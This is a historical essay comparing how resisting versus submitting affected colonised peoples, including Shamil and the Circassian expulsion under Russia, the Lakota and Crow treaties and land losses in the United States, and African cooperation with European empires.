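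Earlier leaders had fared much worse than Shamil. Mansur, who first preached holy war against Russia in the region, died in a fortress in the 1790s. Russian troops killed the first imam, Ghazi Muhammad, in 1832 and displayed his body in a market for several days. Barrett attributes Shamil's better treatment largely to his fame. At least 38 books about him or the Caucasus had appeared in Europe and America in six years. Russians, who had just lost the Crimean War, could present themselves as the civilised conquerors of a great enemy. Shamil's long resistance had made him famous, so it probably improved his own terms.

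Baryatinsky also found Shamil useful. He returned Shamil's family estate at Gimri so that people in Dagestan would hear how well Russia treated him. He and the tsar had Shamil write to Muhammad Emin, who led some of the Circassians, urging him to surrender. Muhammad Emin surrendered in November 1859, before the letter arrived.

Shamil's followers had no such symbolic value. Some found posts under the new government. Jantemir, a Chechen whose petition appears in *Population Transfer* (Hamed-Troyansky 2023), served as a judge and Islamic jurist for five years under Shamil and six more under Russia. But officers could now detain people or expel them from the region by administrative order. Grigoryan (2024) finds that vague rules and the lack of independent oversight made these powers easy to abuse.

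### Customary law under Russian officers

In 1860 Russia made Dagestan a province with nine districts under what it called military-popular administration. Army officers held the senior posts, while local people judged most ordinary disputes. Bobrovnikov (2001) describes the system as indirect rule. Russia also exempted Dagestan's Muslims from conscription.

The historian Michael Kemper sets out the structure of the courts in *‘Adat against Shari’a*:

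| Court | Who sat on it | What it heard |
|---|---|---|
| Village court | The village elder, an Islamic judge (*qadi*) and judges elected by the community | Civil disputes worth up to 100 roubles |
| District court | The Russian district chief, other Russian officials and village deputies | Crimes |
| People's Court of Dagestan | Members appointed by the senior Russian commanders | Appeals |

Officially, the courts used customary law (*adat*) for most matters and Islamic law (*sharia*) only for marriage, divorce and inheritance. The *qadi* in the village court probably made this division less strict in practice. Custom also varied widely. In Gunib district, a murderer had to pay the victim's family 100 roubles in some villages, 40 roubles in others, and bulls in others.

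Shamil and the imams before him fought this customary law as well as Russia, calling it heretical and trying to replace it with sharia. Baryatinsky supported it for that reason and rejected proposals for a network of official Islamic courts. Keeping customary law therefore did not give the resistance what it had wanted. Kemper also points out that colonial empires commonly kept local law to avoid provoking revolt. In 1793 a Russian general imposed Russian criminal law on the Kabardians, an eastern Circassian people, but their opposition made him reopen the old courts within a year. Dagestan would probably have kept some version of its courts even without a thirty-year war, though fear of another war gave Russia a further reason to leave them alone.

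It is less clear how much control villagers kept. Magomedkhanov, Chenciner and Garunova write that Russia restored elected village government, under official supervision, and kept Shamil's administrative districts. But Kemper finds that the district chief now appointed village elders for life, where communities had formerly elected them for two or three years, which was a serious loss of self-government. Russia found the law itself harder to control. Officials compiled written codes of custom, but Chmilevskaya finds no evidence that the courts used them, probably because they differed too much from village practice.

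### What happened to the Chechens?

In 1860 Baryatinsky issued a proclamation promising the Chechens freedom of religion, exemption from conscription, their own courts and secure possession of their land. The promise about land was the hardest to reconcile with Russian policy, because land reforms across the North Caucasus favoured Russian settlers. The Jordan Times' *Forgotten exodus* quotes Hamed-Troyansky as saying that many Muslims lost their land, and that officials often forced them to move to places between new settlements of Cossacks, the soldier-farmers who guarded Russia's frontiers.

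The Chechens revolted in 1864, inspired by the teachings of a Sufi sheikh, Kunta Hajji. Afterwards the Russian and Ottoman governments negotiated a mass emigration, which Hamed-Troyansky calls "semi-forced". In the summer of 1865, 23,057 people, most of them Chechens, left in 28 columns. Musa Kundukhov, a Muslim Ossetian who had made his career in the Russian army, organised the departure and then emigrated too. The army had also singled out the Karabulaks, a people related to the Chechens, as especially rebellious, and it expelled most of them.

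The emigrants wanted to settle together in the Ottoman Empire. Russia objected to any settlement near its border because it expected the emigrants to return or to fight for the sultan. That fear had some basis, since Kundukhov led a regiment of North Caucasian emigrants against Russia when the two empires went to war in 1877.

A much larger revolt broke out in Chechnya and Dagestan during that war. The Russian army suppressed it by 1878, hanged the leaders and exiled thousands of people to the Russian interior, but it did not abolish the system of 1860. Bobrovnikov (1999), in *Суд по адату в дореволюционном Дагестане (1860-1917)*, traces Dagestan's customary courts up to 1917.

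### The Circassians try to submit

*The Circassian Genocide* (Richmond, 2013) gives the fullest account of the western war. It describes the Circassians as a group of peoples with no common ruler, whose assemblies made decisions by unanimous vote but could not enforce them. The Natuhays farmed and traded on the Black Sea coast, the Ubykhs lived around Sochi, the Shapsugs held both coast and mountains, and the Abzakhs lived in the high valleys.

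In November 1859 the Abzakhs accepted Russian demands and signed a truce. A Russian commander, Milenty Olshevsky, later wrote that the truce was a ruse to gain time to move in troops, and an official report of 1864 supports his account. With Shamil defeated, Russia could send its eastern army west, where it had about 70,000 men by 1860.

Baryatinsky's staff considered a milder policy. At a meeting in October 1860 General Grigory Filipson proposed a few forts and roads, an administration suited to Circassian customs, and free trade with the Ottomans. He thought this could get the Shapsugs and Ubykhs to submit, as the Abzakhs and Natuhays had. Milyutin dismissed the idea. Evdokimov proposed instead to clear the mountains completely by sending the inhabitants to the plains or to the Ottoman Empire, and to settle Cossacks in their place. A commission in St Petersburg warned that this would lead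 "not to their submission, but to their extermination". Milyutin nevertheless persuaded the tsar to approve the plan in May 1862.

By then the Circassians had tried to reach a settlement. In June 1861 several peoples met at Sochi and agreed to form a common government. They built a parliament house there, which Russian troops destroyed. That September their delegates met Alexander II, who was touring the region. He was willing to accept their submission if they obeyed the administration and returned Russian deserters.

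The next day the Circassians gave the tsar a petition that listed Russian breaches of the 1859 truce and offered peace if Russia stopped building roads and forts in the mountains. Offended, he gave them a month to choose between moving to the plains and leaving for the Ottoman Empire. Mikhail Venyukov, a geographer attached to Evdokimov's headquarters, believed that Evdokimov had sabotaged the talks by sending a Circassian colonel overnight to persuade the delegates to ask for more. Richmond is unsure whether this changed the petition. But before the meeting, Milyutin had advised the tsar that no peace offer should influence the plan at all.

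Under Russia's stated terms, Circassians who moved to the plains would own their land permanently and keep their own courts. Russian officers described much of the plains as swampy and full of fever. Aheku's *Defeat and Deportation* argues that the offer was never serious because the high command knew the mountain peoples would refuse it. Tens of thousands of Circassians did get the chance to stay in Russia, so the offer was at least partly real. But in 1862 Evdokimov told Venyukov to leave the Bjedukh people off his map because he intended to expel them too, even though they had already agreed to move.

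### The expulsion

The final campaign began in November 1861. Troops went up each valley, burned the villages and food stores, and seized the livestock. They returned a week or two later to destroy any huts built in the meantime. In August 1863 the Abzakhs begged to stay until October to bring in their grain, and in September they asked to remain until spring. Evdokimov refused both requests. His men drove them to the coast in one of the worst winters in years, and typhus and smallpox spread through the crowds waiting there for ships.

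The expulsion also cost Russia very little. The government provided 100,000 roubles, which Richmond calculates as about 21 kopeks a head, while a passage cost about five roubles. Ships built for a few dozen passengers carried as many as 300. A British report in the House of Commons' *Papers respecting the Settlement of Circassian Emigrants in Turkey* says that Russian troops would not let people stay on the coast on any terms. It also describes soldiers massacring about 100 Abzakhs who had surrendered. The last battle took place in May 1864 at Qbaada, in the mountains above Sochi, where the army held a victory parade.

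Estimates of how many people left vary widely, partly because they cover different years. Adolf Berzhe, an official historian of the conquest, counted about 470,000 deportees but thought the true total was much higher. Hamed-Troyansky's *Empire of Refugees* estimates that up to half a million Circassians left between 1863 and 1865. The introduction to the Lausanne Project's interview with him, also titled *Empire of Refugees* (2024), says that about 90 per cent of the Circassian population left between 1860 and the First World War.

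| Estimate by | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Berzhe | Deportees | 470,000, as a minimum |
| Kemal Karpat, a demographer | Departures, 1856–1876 | 2 million |
| Hamed-Troyansky | Circassians who fled, 1863–1865 | Up to 500,000 |
| Richmond | People who boarded ships in 1864 | 600,000–750,000 |
| Richmond | Deaths during Evdokimov's operations | At least 625,000 |

Richmond's figure for deaths is the least certain. He starts with the number who boarded ships and adds 10 per cent for deaths on the coast, 10 per cent for deaths on the way there and 10 per cent for deaths in hiding. These additions account for only about 200,000 to 250,000 deaths. The rest of his figure depends on battle losses that he does not count and on his estimate that 1.25 to 1.5 million Circassians were alive in 1860.

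Many more died after landing. In June 1864 the Russian consul in Trabzon, an Ottoman port, reported 19,000 deaths among 247,000 refugees in and around the city, and 180 to 250 more each day. A French doctor, Sulpice Fauvel, thought disease killed two-thirds of all the refugees that year. Total deaths probably reached the hundreds of thousands, but the evidence does not support a precise number.

### Was it genocide?

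Richmond accepts that Russia made no coordinated effort to slaughter most of the Circassians, and that Circassian men served in its army. But he argues that the commanders knowingly pursued a policy that would destroy a large part of the people, and that this is enough to prove intent under the United Nations' Genocide Convention, whatever the motive. Evdokimov knew what winter on the coast was like and kept sending people there. In November 1863 Baryatinsky wrote that the army would have to "exterminate the mountaineers" before they would agree to Russian demands.

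The commanders' own letters rule out the claim by some Russian historians that the Circassians chose to leave and that the deaths were an accident caused by unexpected numbers. A stronger objection to calling the expulsion genocide is that expelling a group is not in itself genocide without an intent to destroy it, as the International Court of Justice held in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia. Hamed-Troyansky calls the events of 1862 to 1864 ethnic cleansing, while Georgia's parliament adopted the word genocide in 2011. The disagreement is mainly about whether knowing that a policy will kill a large part of a people amounts to intending to destroy them, and much less about the basic facts of the expulsion.

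### Coast, land, leadership or timing?

A single ruler like Shamil probably could not have saved the Circassians' country, though he might have received a pension and a house. Milyutin told the tsar that the Circassians were too divided to keep any treaty, but Shamil never signed a peace for Dagestan either. Most of Dagestan's communities had submitted separately before he surrendered, and Russia accepted their submission. Among the Circassians, the Natuhays had submitted too, but Evdokimov still drove them out.

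Circassia's Black Sea coast explains more of the difference. The Crimean War had shown that Britain and France could send fleets there, but their ships could not reach the Caspian, where Dagestan lies. Milyutin wrote that once Cossacks had replaced the mountain peoples, Russia would no longer risk losing the Caucasus "at the first break with the naval powers". The coast even explains why Russia expelled peoples who lived inland, since Evdokimov expected Ottoman agents to stir up any Circassians who remained within reach.

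Russia also wanted the land for settlers. Rostislav Fadeev, an officer who wrote a history of the war, said that the state needed the Circassians' land but not the Circassians themselves. In 1861 the tsar spoke of permanently replacing them with a Russian Christian population. The government wanted the land largely because it feared for the coast and wanted loyal people holding the region. Good farmland was probably a lesser attraction, at least in the mountains, where many of the new Cossack settlers did not know how to live and some starved. Customary law was not the obstacle, since the tsar had offered the Circassians their own courts on the plains.

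Foreign sympathy made the Circassians' situation worse. In 1861 a delegation that included Ottoman and British representatives promised them international recognition if they united, but no help followed. The possibility of British intervention gave Milyutin an argument for finishing the expulsion quickly. The Ottomans were also willing to take Muslim refugees, which gave Russia somewhere to send the Circassians, although the sultan's government repeatedly asked Russia to slow down.

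Timing mattered because Shamil's defeat made the Circassians much easier to fight. In Fearon's terms, Russia had less to lose from war, so the most it would concede also fell. But military strength alone did not lead Russia to expel everyone it could. In 1865, after the Chechens had revolted, Russia was just as strong, yet it moved about 23,000 people out of the region and left most Chechens where they were. The Ottomans had agreed to take only 5,000 families, which may have limited the number. Still, Russia seems to have wanted an obedient population in the east and an empty coast in the west.

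If so, the Circassians' decision to fight on after 1859 may have harmed them less than it appears. The fighting added to the deaths, and if everyone had surrendered earlier, Filipson might have had a stronger case for a milder policy. But the Abzakhs signed a truce, sold food to the Russian army and asked only to harvest their crops, and they still lost their country, as did the Ubykhs, who fought to the end.

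## What did the Plains nations win by treaty, and how was it lost?

In 1861 the Circassians offered Russia peace if it stopped building roads and forts in their mountains, and the tsar replied with an ultimatum. Five years later the Lakota (the western Sioux) made much the same demand of the United States. By August 1868 the army had left the forts, and a new treaty closed the road and reserved about half of what is now South Dakota for the Sioux. They lost the most valuable part of this land within nine years and half of the rest in 1889.

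### Red Cloud's War

The road was the Bozeman Trail, which crossed the Powder River country in present-day Wyoming on its way to the Montana goldfields. In a treaty of 1851, the Plains peoples had let the government build roads and military posts on their lands in return for $50,000 a year for fifty years. The Senate then cut the term to ten years, with a possible five more, and the Plains peoples never ratified the change. The Indian Peace Commission, which Congress created in 1867 to end the fighting on the Plains, thought these peoples had some right to consider themselves released from the treaty once the payments stopped.

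In 1866 the army garrisoned three forts along the trail, although other officials were still trying to negotiate. Red Cloud, a leader of the Oglala Lakota, walked out of the talks. Fighting began in July. Lakota warriors and their Cheyenne and Arapaho allies besieged the forts so closely that soldiers had to fight for wood and hay. On 21 December they killed all 81 men in a force under William Fetterman.

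The government could have sent more troops, and the law that created the commission allowed it to raise up to 4,000 volunteers if talks failed. But the expense alarmed members of Congress. *The Beginning of the End* (Oman, 2002) reports that some put the cost of the war at nearly $1 million for every Indian killed, and the cost of just defending the frontier at $1 million to $2 million a week. Those figures come from a heated debate and may be too high. General William Sherman, who commanded on the Plains, warned that fifty hostile Indians could tie down 3,000 soldiers. The commissioners found that emigrants could not use the Bozeman Trail while the war lasted, and concluded that it "costs less to civilize than to kill".

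In Fearon's terms, the Lakota had raised the cost of war. They were also demanding something the government could do without. The Union Pacific railway was moving west, and the commissioners had heard that travellers could leave it farther along and take a better road to Montana, west of the Bighorn Mountains. The Lakota did not object to that route. Congress cared more about the railways. It had instructed the commission to secure railway routes and find land for reservations, according to the National Archives' *The Last Attempt* (2022).

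On 2 March 1868 Ulysses Grant, then head of the army, told Sherman to prepare to abandon the forts. Red Cloud would not rely on a promise, and reportedly sent word that he would come and talk when he saw the soldiers leaving. The troops left the northernmost fort on 29 July, and his men burned it the next morning. He signed the treaty in November, after the army had abandoned all three forts. Getting the main concession before signing was a sensible way to guard against a broken promise, but he could not do the same with promises that would take decades to carry out.

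### Which terms did the fighting win?

The government published the agreement as the *Treaty with the Sioux Indians*. Its main terms had different origins.

| Subject | What the government promised | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forts and road | To abandon the Powder River forts and close the road to Montana | Lakota military success |
| Hunting territory | To keep whites out of the country north of the North Platte River and east of the Bighorn summits, unless the Indians consented | Mostly Lakota military success |
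| Great Sioux Reservation | "Absolute and undisturbed use" of the land between the Missouri River and the 104th meridian | A government plan that predated the talks |
| Supplies | Clothing for thirty years, and a pound of meat and a pound of flour a day for four years to those who settled | A policy of turning hunters into farmers |
| Consent | No sale of reservation land held in common unless three-fourths of adult men signed | Already in the treaties of 1867 |

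The commission's report helps separate what the Lakota won from what the government already wanted. In January 1868, before any commissioner had met Red Cloud, it proposed a northern reservation with the same four boundaries that appeared in the treaty. It suggested a hunting privilege along the Powder River only as a concession, in case the Lakota refused to leave. The reservation kept the Sioux away from the main railway routes. The commissioners hoped to gather 54,126 people there, only about half of them Sioux, but the treaty allowed other tribes to join only if the Sioux and the government both agreed.

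The rule about three-fourths of adult men appeared in the treaties the commission made with the Kiowa, Comanche, Cheyenne and other southern peoples at Medicine Lodge Creek, Kansas, in October 1867. A people did not have to fight to be offered land, schools and supplies. Oman notes that the Eastern Shoshone and Bannock, who were at peace with the United States, received almost identical provisions in July 1868.

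This comparison may understate what fighting achieved. Congress sent the commission because wars across the Plains had become too expensive, and peaceful peoples may have received better offers because others had fought. Similarly, the Dutch paid cooperative chiefs in Aceh well because other Acehnese were still fighting.

Under the treaty, the Lakota surrendered the right to live permanently outside the reservation, agreed to send their children to school, and dropped their opposition to the railways then under construction. They also promised not to object to future roads and railways across the reservation, as long as the government paid damages. These concessions contradict a historian's 1904 description of the treaty as the only case in which the government fought a war and then made peace by "conceding everything demanded by the enemy and exacting nothing in return". The Supreme Court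 quoted that description in its 1980 judgment on the Black Hills, which FindLaw reproduces.

Neville and Anderson (2013), in *The Diminishment of the Great Sioux Reservation*, put the Sioux territory recognised in 1851 at about 60 million acres, more than twice the size of the 1868 reservation. The hunting territory made up for part of the land they gave up. Some of that hunting territory had belonged to the Crow in 1851, before the Lakota drove them out.

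Those who signed did not necessarily know what they were agreeing to. Oman concludes that the Lakota mostly learned the treaty's full contents only after Red Cloud visited Washington in 1870. They might never have consented if they had understood that the government expected them to farm near the Missouri River.

### Promises with a time limit

Under the treaty, the Lakota could hunt outside the reservation only while enough buffalo remained there "to justify the chase". The commissioners wrote that the game would be gone after a few years of peace, and that forcing the older men to stop hunting sooner would cause a war. The hunting clause let the government put off that conflict until the Lakota would be weaker. The promise to keep whites out of the hunting territory, however, had no time limit.

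The commissioners soon turned against the hunting rights. War had broken out again on the southern Plains, partly because the government was slow to deliver the goods it had promised there. In October 1868, the month before Red Cloud signed his treaty, they recommended in their final report that Indians no longer be allowed to hunt outside their reservations and that the government stop making treaties with tribes.

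The government soon gained power over the Lakota through the food it supplied. Their right to rations ended in 1872, but Congress spent more than $1 million to feed them in each of the next two years. Many lived near government agencies and depended on these supplies. Washington had worried in 1867 about what the Lakota could do to the railways, but by the mid-1870s it could threaten many of them with hunger.

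### The Black Hills

In 1874 Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led an army expedition into the Black Hills, in the west of the reservation, and reported gold. Prospectors followed. The army had orders to keep them out, by force if necessary, but its commanders were half-hearted. General Philip Sheridan said he would gladly support settlement if Congress ended the Indians' treaty rights.

The government first tried to buy the Black Hills. In 1875 it offered $6 million, or $400,000 a year in rent, while Lakota leaders wanted at least $70 million. The Indian Claims Commission later valued the hills at $17.1 million as of 1877, so there may have been a price both sides would accept. Some Lakota, though, would probably have refused to sell for any sum. The government had little reason to raise its offer, since it could let miners take the land for nothing. In November President Grant secretly decided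 that the army would stop keeping them out.

In December the commissioner of Indian affairs ordered all Lakota who were hunting away from the reservation to return by 31 January 1876. The treaty allowed them to hunt where they were, and the severe winter made it impossible to comply. The government then declared them hostile and sent the army after them. On 25 June, Lakota and Cheyenne warriors killed Custer and every man in the detachment he led at the Little Bighorn River.

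The victory at the Little Bighorn was bigger than the one over Fetterman, but it won no concessions. In 1868 the government could get peace by giving up a road that the railway was making unnecessary, but in 1876 it would have had to remove thousands of miners from a goldfield. The land had become much more valuable, and railways had made it cheaper to move soldiers and supplies. In Fearon's model, both changes reduce the share that a conqueror will concede.

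In August Congress voted to stop paying for the Sioux's food unless they ceded the Black Hills and gave up their hunting territory. A new commission arrived in September with an agreement already written. The commission ignored the three-fourths rule and presented the text only to chiefs and leading men. About 10 per cent of adult Sioux men signed. Congress made the agreement law on 28 February 1877. The Sioux could not challenge it in court until 1920, when Congress allowed them to sue over the treaty.

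Some historians see the threat to cut off food as a reaction to Custer's defeat, but the Supreme Court noted that the timing does not prove this. The government had been trying to get the Black Hills since 1875, so the war was probably not its motive. But the war did make the Lakota easier to coerce, because the army took guns and horses from those who surrendered, which left them completely dependent on rations.

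The Act of 1877 removed well over 7 million acres from the west of the reservation and added about 900,000 acres of grazing land in the north. The government also promised to feed the Sioux until they could support themselves, provided their children went to school and those with farmland worked it. Over the next three-quarters of a century it spent at least $43 million on this food. The commitment was longer than the four years of rations in the 1868 treaty, but the Sioux now needed the food because they had lost their hunting grounds.

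The government also tried to move the Sioux to Indian Territory, in present-day Oklahoma, but they stayed in Dakota. *The Sioux Nation and Indian Territory* (1976) discusses the attempt.

### The division of 1889

Large bison herds still lived in eastern Montana in 1877, so the loss of the bison cannot by itself explain that year's cession. Hunters wiped out those herds between 1880 and 1883, and ranchers replaced them with more than 600,000 cattle. Without the bison, the Lakota could not have fed themselves through a long war even if they had recovered their guns and horses. The Northern Pacific railway reached Miles City, in the middle of this region, in 1881, so an army supplied by rail could also have reached them much faster than in 1866.

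They still had the three-fourths rule, which helped them more in the 1880s than it had in 1876. According to *A History of the Sioux Agreement*, a railway company's plan for a line to the Black Hills prompted the government to ask for about 11 million acres, half of the remaining reservation. Its commissioners failed to collect enough signatures, and Congress did not ratify the deal. Congress tried again in 1888, offering 50 cents an acre for most of the land, but too few men signed.

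The Act of 1889 raised the price to $1.25 an acre for land that settlers bought in the first three years, falling to 50 cents after five. General George Crook, who had fought the Lakota in 1876, led the commission that sought their consent. *Indians 101 President Benjamin Harrison and Indian Reservations*, a history blog on Daily Kos, says he provided lavish feasts. By July he had the signatures he needed. The Lakota men's refusal to sign had delayed the loss for several years and raised the price without any fighting. It is not obvious why Congress respected a rule it had ignored in 1877. Perhaps the treaty was harder to disregard without a war as an excuse.

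The U.S. Congress set aside separate reservations for the people at each agency, including Standing Rock, and opened the land between the reservations to settlers. The table shows how the territory shrank.

| Year | What changed | Approximate acreage |
|---|---|---|
| 1851 | Treaty recognised Sioux territory | 60 million |
| 1868 | Treaty created the Great Sioux Reservation | 25–28 million, plus the hunting territory |
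| 1877 | Congress took the Black Hills and the hunting territory | More than 7 million lost from the reservation and 0.9 million added, leaving about 22 million |
| 1889 | Congress divided the reservation into six | 11 million lost, leaving about 11 million |

The 1868 figure is an estimate because the treaty gave no acreage. Half of South Dakota is about 25 million acres, but working backwards from the later cessions gives about 28 million. Some histories put the 1889 loss nearer 9 million acres.

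The new arrangement brought hardship almost at once. Indigenous America Calendar's *February 10, 1890* reports that the government halved beef rations after Congress cut funding on the basis of a faulty census. The separate reservations and limits on travel between them also made it harder for the Lakota to organise common opposition.

### How did the Northern Cheyenne get home?

The Northern Cheyenne had fought beside the Lakota at the Little Bighorn. In 1877 the government sent many of them to live with the Southern Cheyenne in Indian Territory, where they suffered from disease and poor rations. Freeburg, an army major who studied their escape, says that nearly 300 men, women and children left in September 1878, after about 13 months there. Little Wolf and Dull Knife led them.

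The two groups separated on the way north. The army captured Dull Knife's people and held them at Fort Robinson in Nebraska. When they broke out in January 1879 rather than return south, soldiers killed dozens of them. Little Wolf's group reached Montana and surrendered that spring to Lieutenant William Philo Clark, an officer he had known as a scout. Barely half of those who had left Indian Territory got home that spring, according to *Beyond the Violence* (Allison, 2012).

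President Chester Arthur created a reservation for the Cheyenne in 1884. Allison thinks that their farming, and the support it won them from army officers, explains this better than their flight does, though popular histories treat the reservation as a reward for the flight. Arthur's order came more than five years after the escape, and in the meantime officials considered sending the Cheyenne south again or placing them with the Crow or the Sioux.

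At Fort Keogh in Montana, Colonel Nelson Miles officially held the Cheyenne as prisoners of war, which let him avoid sending them to a reservation elsewhere. By the end of 1879 they had planted 38 acres and were raising cattle. They went without government rations for about five years. From 1880 Miles let families leave the fort to hunt, and many settled along Rosebud Creek and the Tongue River, though he had no legal authority to settle them there.

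Ranchers wanted the same valleys for driving cattle to the new railway at Miles City. They accused the Cheyenne of killing their animals, but two government investigators found little evidence for this. The second, M. R. Barr, would have preferred to move the Cheyenne to better farmland, but they were determined to stay. He recommended a small reservation around Rosebud Creek, which left the Tongue River to the ranchers.

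Hill, in *General Miles Put Us Here*, emphasises the Cheyenne's alliance with the army. Some of them had surrendered to Miles in 1877 and scouted for him, and their leader Two Moons was already at Fort Keogh when Little Wolf arrived. They had avoided lasting exile in the south without having to escape. Little Wolf also enlisted, serving as a sergeant against his former allies, Sitting Bull's Lakota. Farming and scouting are hard to separate as causes, because Miles valued both and the same families did both.

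The flight still mattered more than Allison allows. Without it, Little Wolf's people would not have been in Montana to farm or scout. In a letter that Allison himself quotes, Clark asked his superiors to let them stay. He warned that they might throw themselves on the soldiers' bayonets if ordered back, and promised that they would make some of the army's best allies. His superiors therefore had reason to fear bloodshed from another removal and to want Cheyenne help. The escape probably won permission to stay in 1879, while scouting, farming and officers' support turned that permission into a reservation.

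The terms were also weak because no treaty protected the land, Congress provided no money to run the reservation, and white settlers had already claimed its best farmland. By 1886, after drought, fire and insects had ruined the crops, the Cheyenne depended on rations that were too small to live on. Sources disagree about the reservation's original size. Some give 371,200 acres, while the heading of Arthur's *Executive Order* gives 765 square miles, or about 490,000 acres, a figure that may include land added later. In 1900 McKinley's *Executive Order* set apart an enlarged reservation for the Cheyenne's "permanent use and occupation", and the government removed many of the white settlers. The reservation still covers more than 400,000 acres.

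### Larger reservations or a later loss?

Red Cloud's War won the Lakota the closure of the road and the use of the hunting territory for about eight years. It is much less clear that the war won them the Great Sioux Reservation, since the commission had drawn the boundaries before negotiating with Red Cloud. The wider wars on the Plains may have persuaded Congress to offer large reservations at all, but Congress also wanted reservations to clear the railway routes.

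The claim that fighting only changed the date of the loss fits the hunting territory well but the reservations less well, because the Sioux still had about 11 million acres in Dakota after 1889 and the Northern Cheyenne had returned to Montana. Even these outcomes, which people often credit to war, came partly from refusing to sign, scouting and farming.

The historian Colin Calloway argues that treaties did more than warfare to deprive Native peoples of their land, according to *Indian Treaties Redux*, a review of his book in Commonplace. The agreement of 1868 supports his argument, because the Lakota signed away the right to live on millions of acres even though they had won the war.

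## Did peoples who submitted or made alliances fare better?

The Crow were at peace with the United States in 1868, yet they signed away more than three-quarters of their territory that year. Cooperation did not guarantee that a people would keep its land. Since the 1960s, historians have debated, mostly using evidence from Africa, whether it usually brought better terms than fighting.

### Was resistance futile?

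In 1962 the historians Ronald Robinson and John Gallagher called African resistance a "romantic, reactionary struggle against the facts" (quoted in Ross 1979, *African Resistance to the Imposition of Colonialism*). They expected the rulers of urban, commercial states to come to terms with the Europeans, and thought aristocracies that lived by slave-raiding and plunder had less to lose by fighting. In the same year Roland Oliver and John Fage argued in *A Short History of Africa* that far-sighted rulers could see they would gain much by negotiating and nothing by resisting. In their view, rulers who fought risked losing their land, perhaps to neighbours who had sided with the invader.

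Terence Ranger, a historian of Southern Rhodesia, disagreed with these views in *Connexions between ‘Primary Resistance’ Movements and Modern Mass Nationalism* (1968). He linked early resistance to later nationalism and thought some revolts had improved the rebels' position. The obvious examples are the Basotho in the Gun War and the Ndebele in 1896.

A year later Ranger denied that the societies that resisted differed in structure or motive from those that cooperated. Almost every African state looked for some way to work with the Europeans but also had something it would fight for. He thought, however, that a society needed a certain size and political organisation to make the choice at all. Shula Marks soon produced a counterexample, the Khoisan hunters of South Africa, who fought a guerrilla war for nearly two centuries with very little central authority.

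Ross finds Robinson and Gallagher's hypothesis attractive but untrue. In his view the choice depended on local circumstances, such as how hard the Europeans pressed, who a people's enemies were and who happened to make the first alliance with the whites.

If Ross is right, comparing fighters with cooperators is somewhat more reliable, because the two groups were not different kinds of society to begin with. But the local circumstances could still distort the comparison. Where Europeans pressed hardest for land, people had more reason to fight and would probably have received bad terms whatever they did, which would make resistance look more harmful than it was.

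### Why empires paid for help

Robinson's later theory gives a better reason to expect that cooperation helped those who offered it. As Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues summarise it in *Cooperation and Empire*, European empires depended on local collaborators to establish and run them, and ended partly because they lost that support. No empire could send out enough governors, soldiers and tax collectors to run a conquered country alone. According to *Informal Empire*, an essay on the history of that term, collaboration also explained how Britain could dominate countries it never formally ruled.

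People who could supply this help could ask for something in return. In the late eighteenth century the Nizam of Hyderabad, in southern India, would cooperate with Britain only if he got troops to use against his Indian enemies. The first British envoys to his court had to follow its diplomatic customs, and the court saw them as possible clients or, at best, auxiliaries.

Northern Nigeria's Muslim rulers also benefited from cooperating. Bolt and Gardner find in *How Africans Shaped British Colonial Institutions* that the emirs often gained authority over their subjects while losing control of their external affairs. Britain often strengthened the rivals of states that resisted, such as Asante in the Gold Coast. When the Yoruba city of Ibadan did not cooperate, British officials tried to revive the old supremacy of Oyo, another Yoruba state.

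British troops took Kano and Sokoto by force in 1903, so the emirates are an imperfect example of peaceful submission. They also had strong administrations before the British arrived, which made them unusually useful to the colonial government. But they fought only briefly and kept more internal power than many peoples who held out for decades.

An ally's bargaining power could disappear as the empire grew stronger. In Ross's description of John Lonsdale's study of western Kenya between 1894 and 1908, the British at first had to work in close partnership with their African allies. They then gained enough influence to choose which leaders to support, but still asked for little. Later they began to demand labour, and the strain led to more armed clashes, some with former allies. By the end, African leaders who had once raided their neighbours alongside the British were coercing their own people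 on British orders.

Bührer and colleagues accept that even the weaker partner had some bargaining power, but they criticise Robinson for concentrating on elites. They also warn that colonial agents often obtained declarations of consent by coercion, and that the colonial state usually turned to force when cooperation failed. Some peoples whom historians count as allies may therefore have had little choice.

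### The Crow and the Lakota

The Crow are the closest comparison for the Lakota. They hunted on the same Plains, joined the same treaty in 1851 and dealt with the same peace commission in 1868. They had good reason to side with the United States because the Lakota were driving them off their hunting grounds. In June 1876 about 175 Crow warriors rode with General Crook against the Lakota and Cheyenne, and Crow scouts accompanied Custer to the Little Bighorn.

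Native News, a University of Montana journalism project, describes the Crow treaty of 1868 as a sale of about 30 million acres. The Supreme Court traced what happened to the Crow's remaining land in *Montana v. United States* (1981, reproduced on FindLaw).

| Date | Crow land, in acres | Sioux land, in acres |
|---|---|---|
| 1851 | 38.5 million | About 60 million |
| 1868 | About 8 million | 25–28 million, plus the hunting territory |
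| 1877 | No cut that year | About 22 million |
| 1889 | Reduced by an Act of 1882 | About 11 million |
| After further Acts of 1891, 1904 and 1937 | Slightly under 2.3 million | Not comparable |

In 1868 the Crow, who were allies of the United States, kept about 21 per cent of their 1851 territory, while the Sioux, who were its enemies, kept more than 40 per cent. But there were several times as many Sioux as Crow, so the Crow had more reservation land per person. The 1851 boundaries also gave the Crow some country that they could not hold against the Lakota, so they had already lost part of their territory to another Native people before the United States took it.

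The treaty of 1868 came before the Crow helped the army in 1876, so the years after the war are a better test of what they gained by helping. Congress took the Black Hills from the Lakota in 1877, and the army also took guns and horses from them. Congress did not begin to reduce the Crow reservation until 1882. By then the army no longer needed Crow help against the Lakota, which fits Robinson's theory, although settlers would have wanted the land in any case.

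The Crow treaty of 1868 gave much the same written protection as the Lakota one. After 1887, Congress allowed individual Crow to receive plots that they could sell to outsiders 25 years later. By 1981, non-Indians owned about 28 per cent of the reservation. That year, the Supreme Court ruled that the Crow could not regulate hunting and fishing by outsiders on this land, and that the bed of the Bighorn River belonged to Montana.

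The alliance probably spared the Crow the deaths and hunger of a war against the army, and the immediate punishment the Lakota suffered. It did much less to protect Crow land over the following decades.

### Protection through diplomacy

Bechuanaland, now Botswana, is a better example of what peaceful negotiation could achieve. Britain declared a protectorate there in 1885 to keep the road north from the Cape out of German and Boer hands, and Kgama of the Ngwato welcomed it. Ten years later the British government planned to transfer the territory to Cecil Rhodes's chartered company. Kgama and two other rulers, Sebele and Bathoen, travelled to Britain and, with missionaries' help, campaigned against the transfer. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, agreed to keep them under the Crown. In return the three rulers gave up a strip of land for a railway and accepted a tax.

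They were also lucky. Within weeks, company forces raided the Transvaal in a failed attempt to overthrow its government. The scandal discredited Rhodes and ended any prospect that his company would govern the rest of the protectorate.

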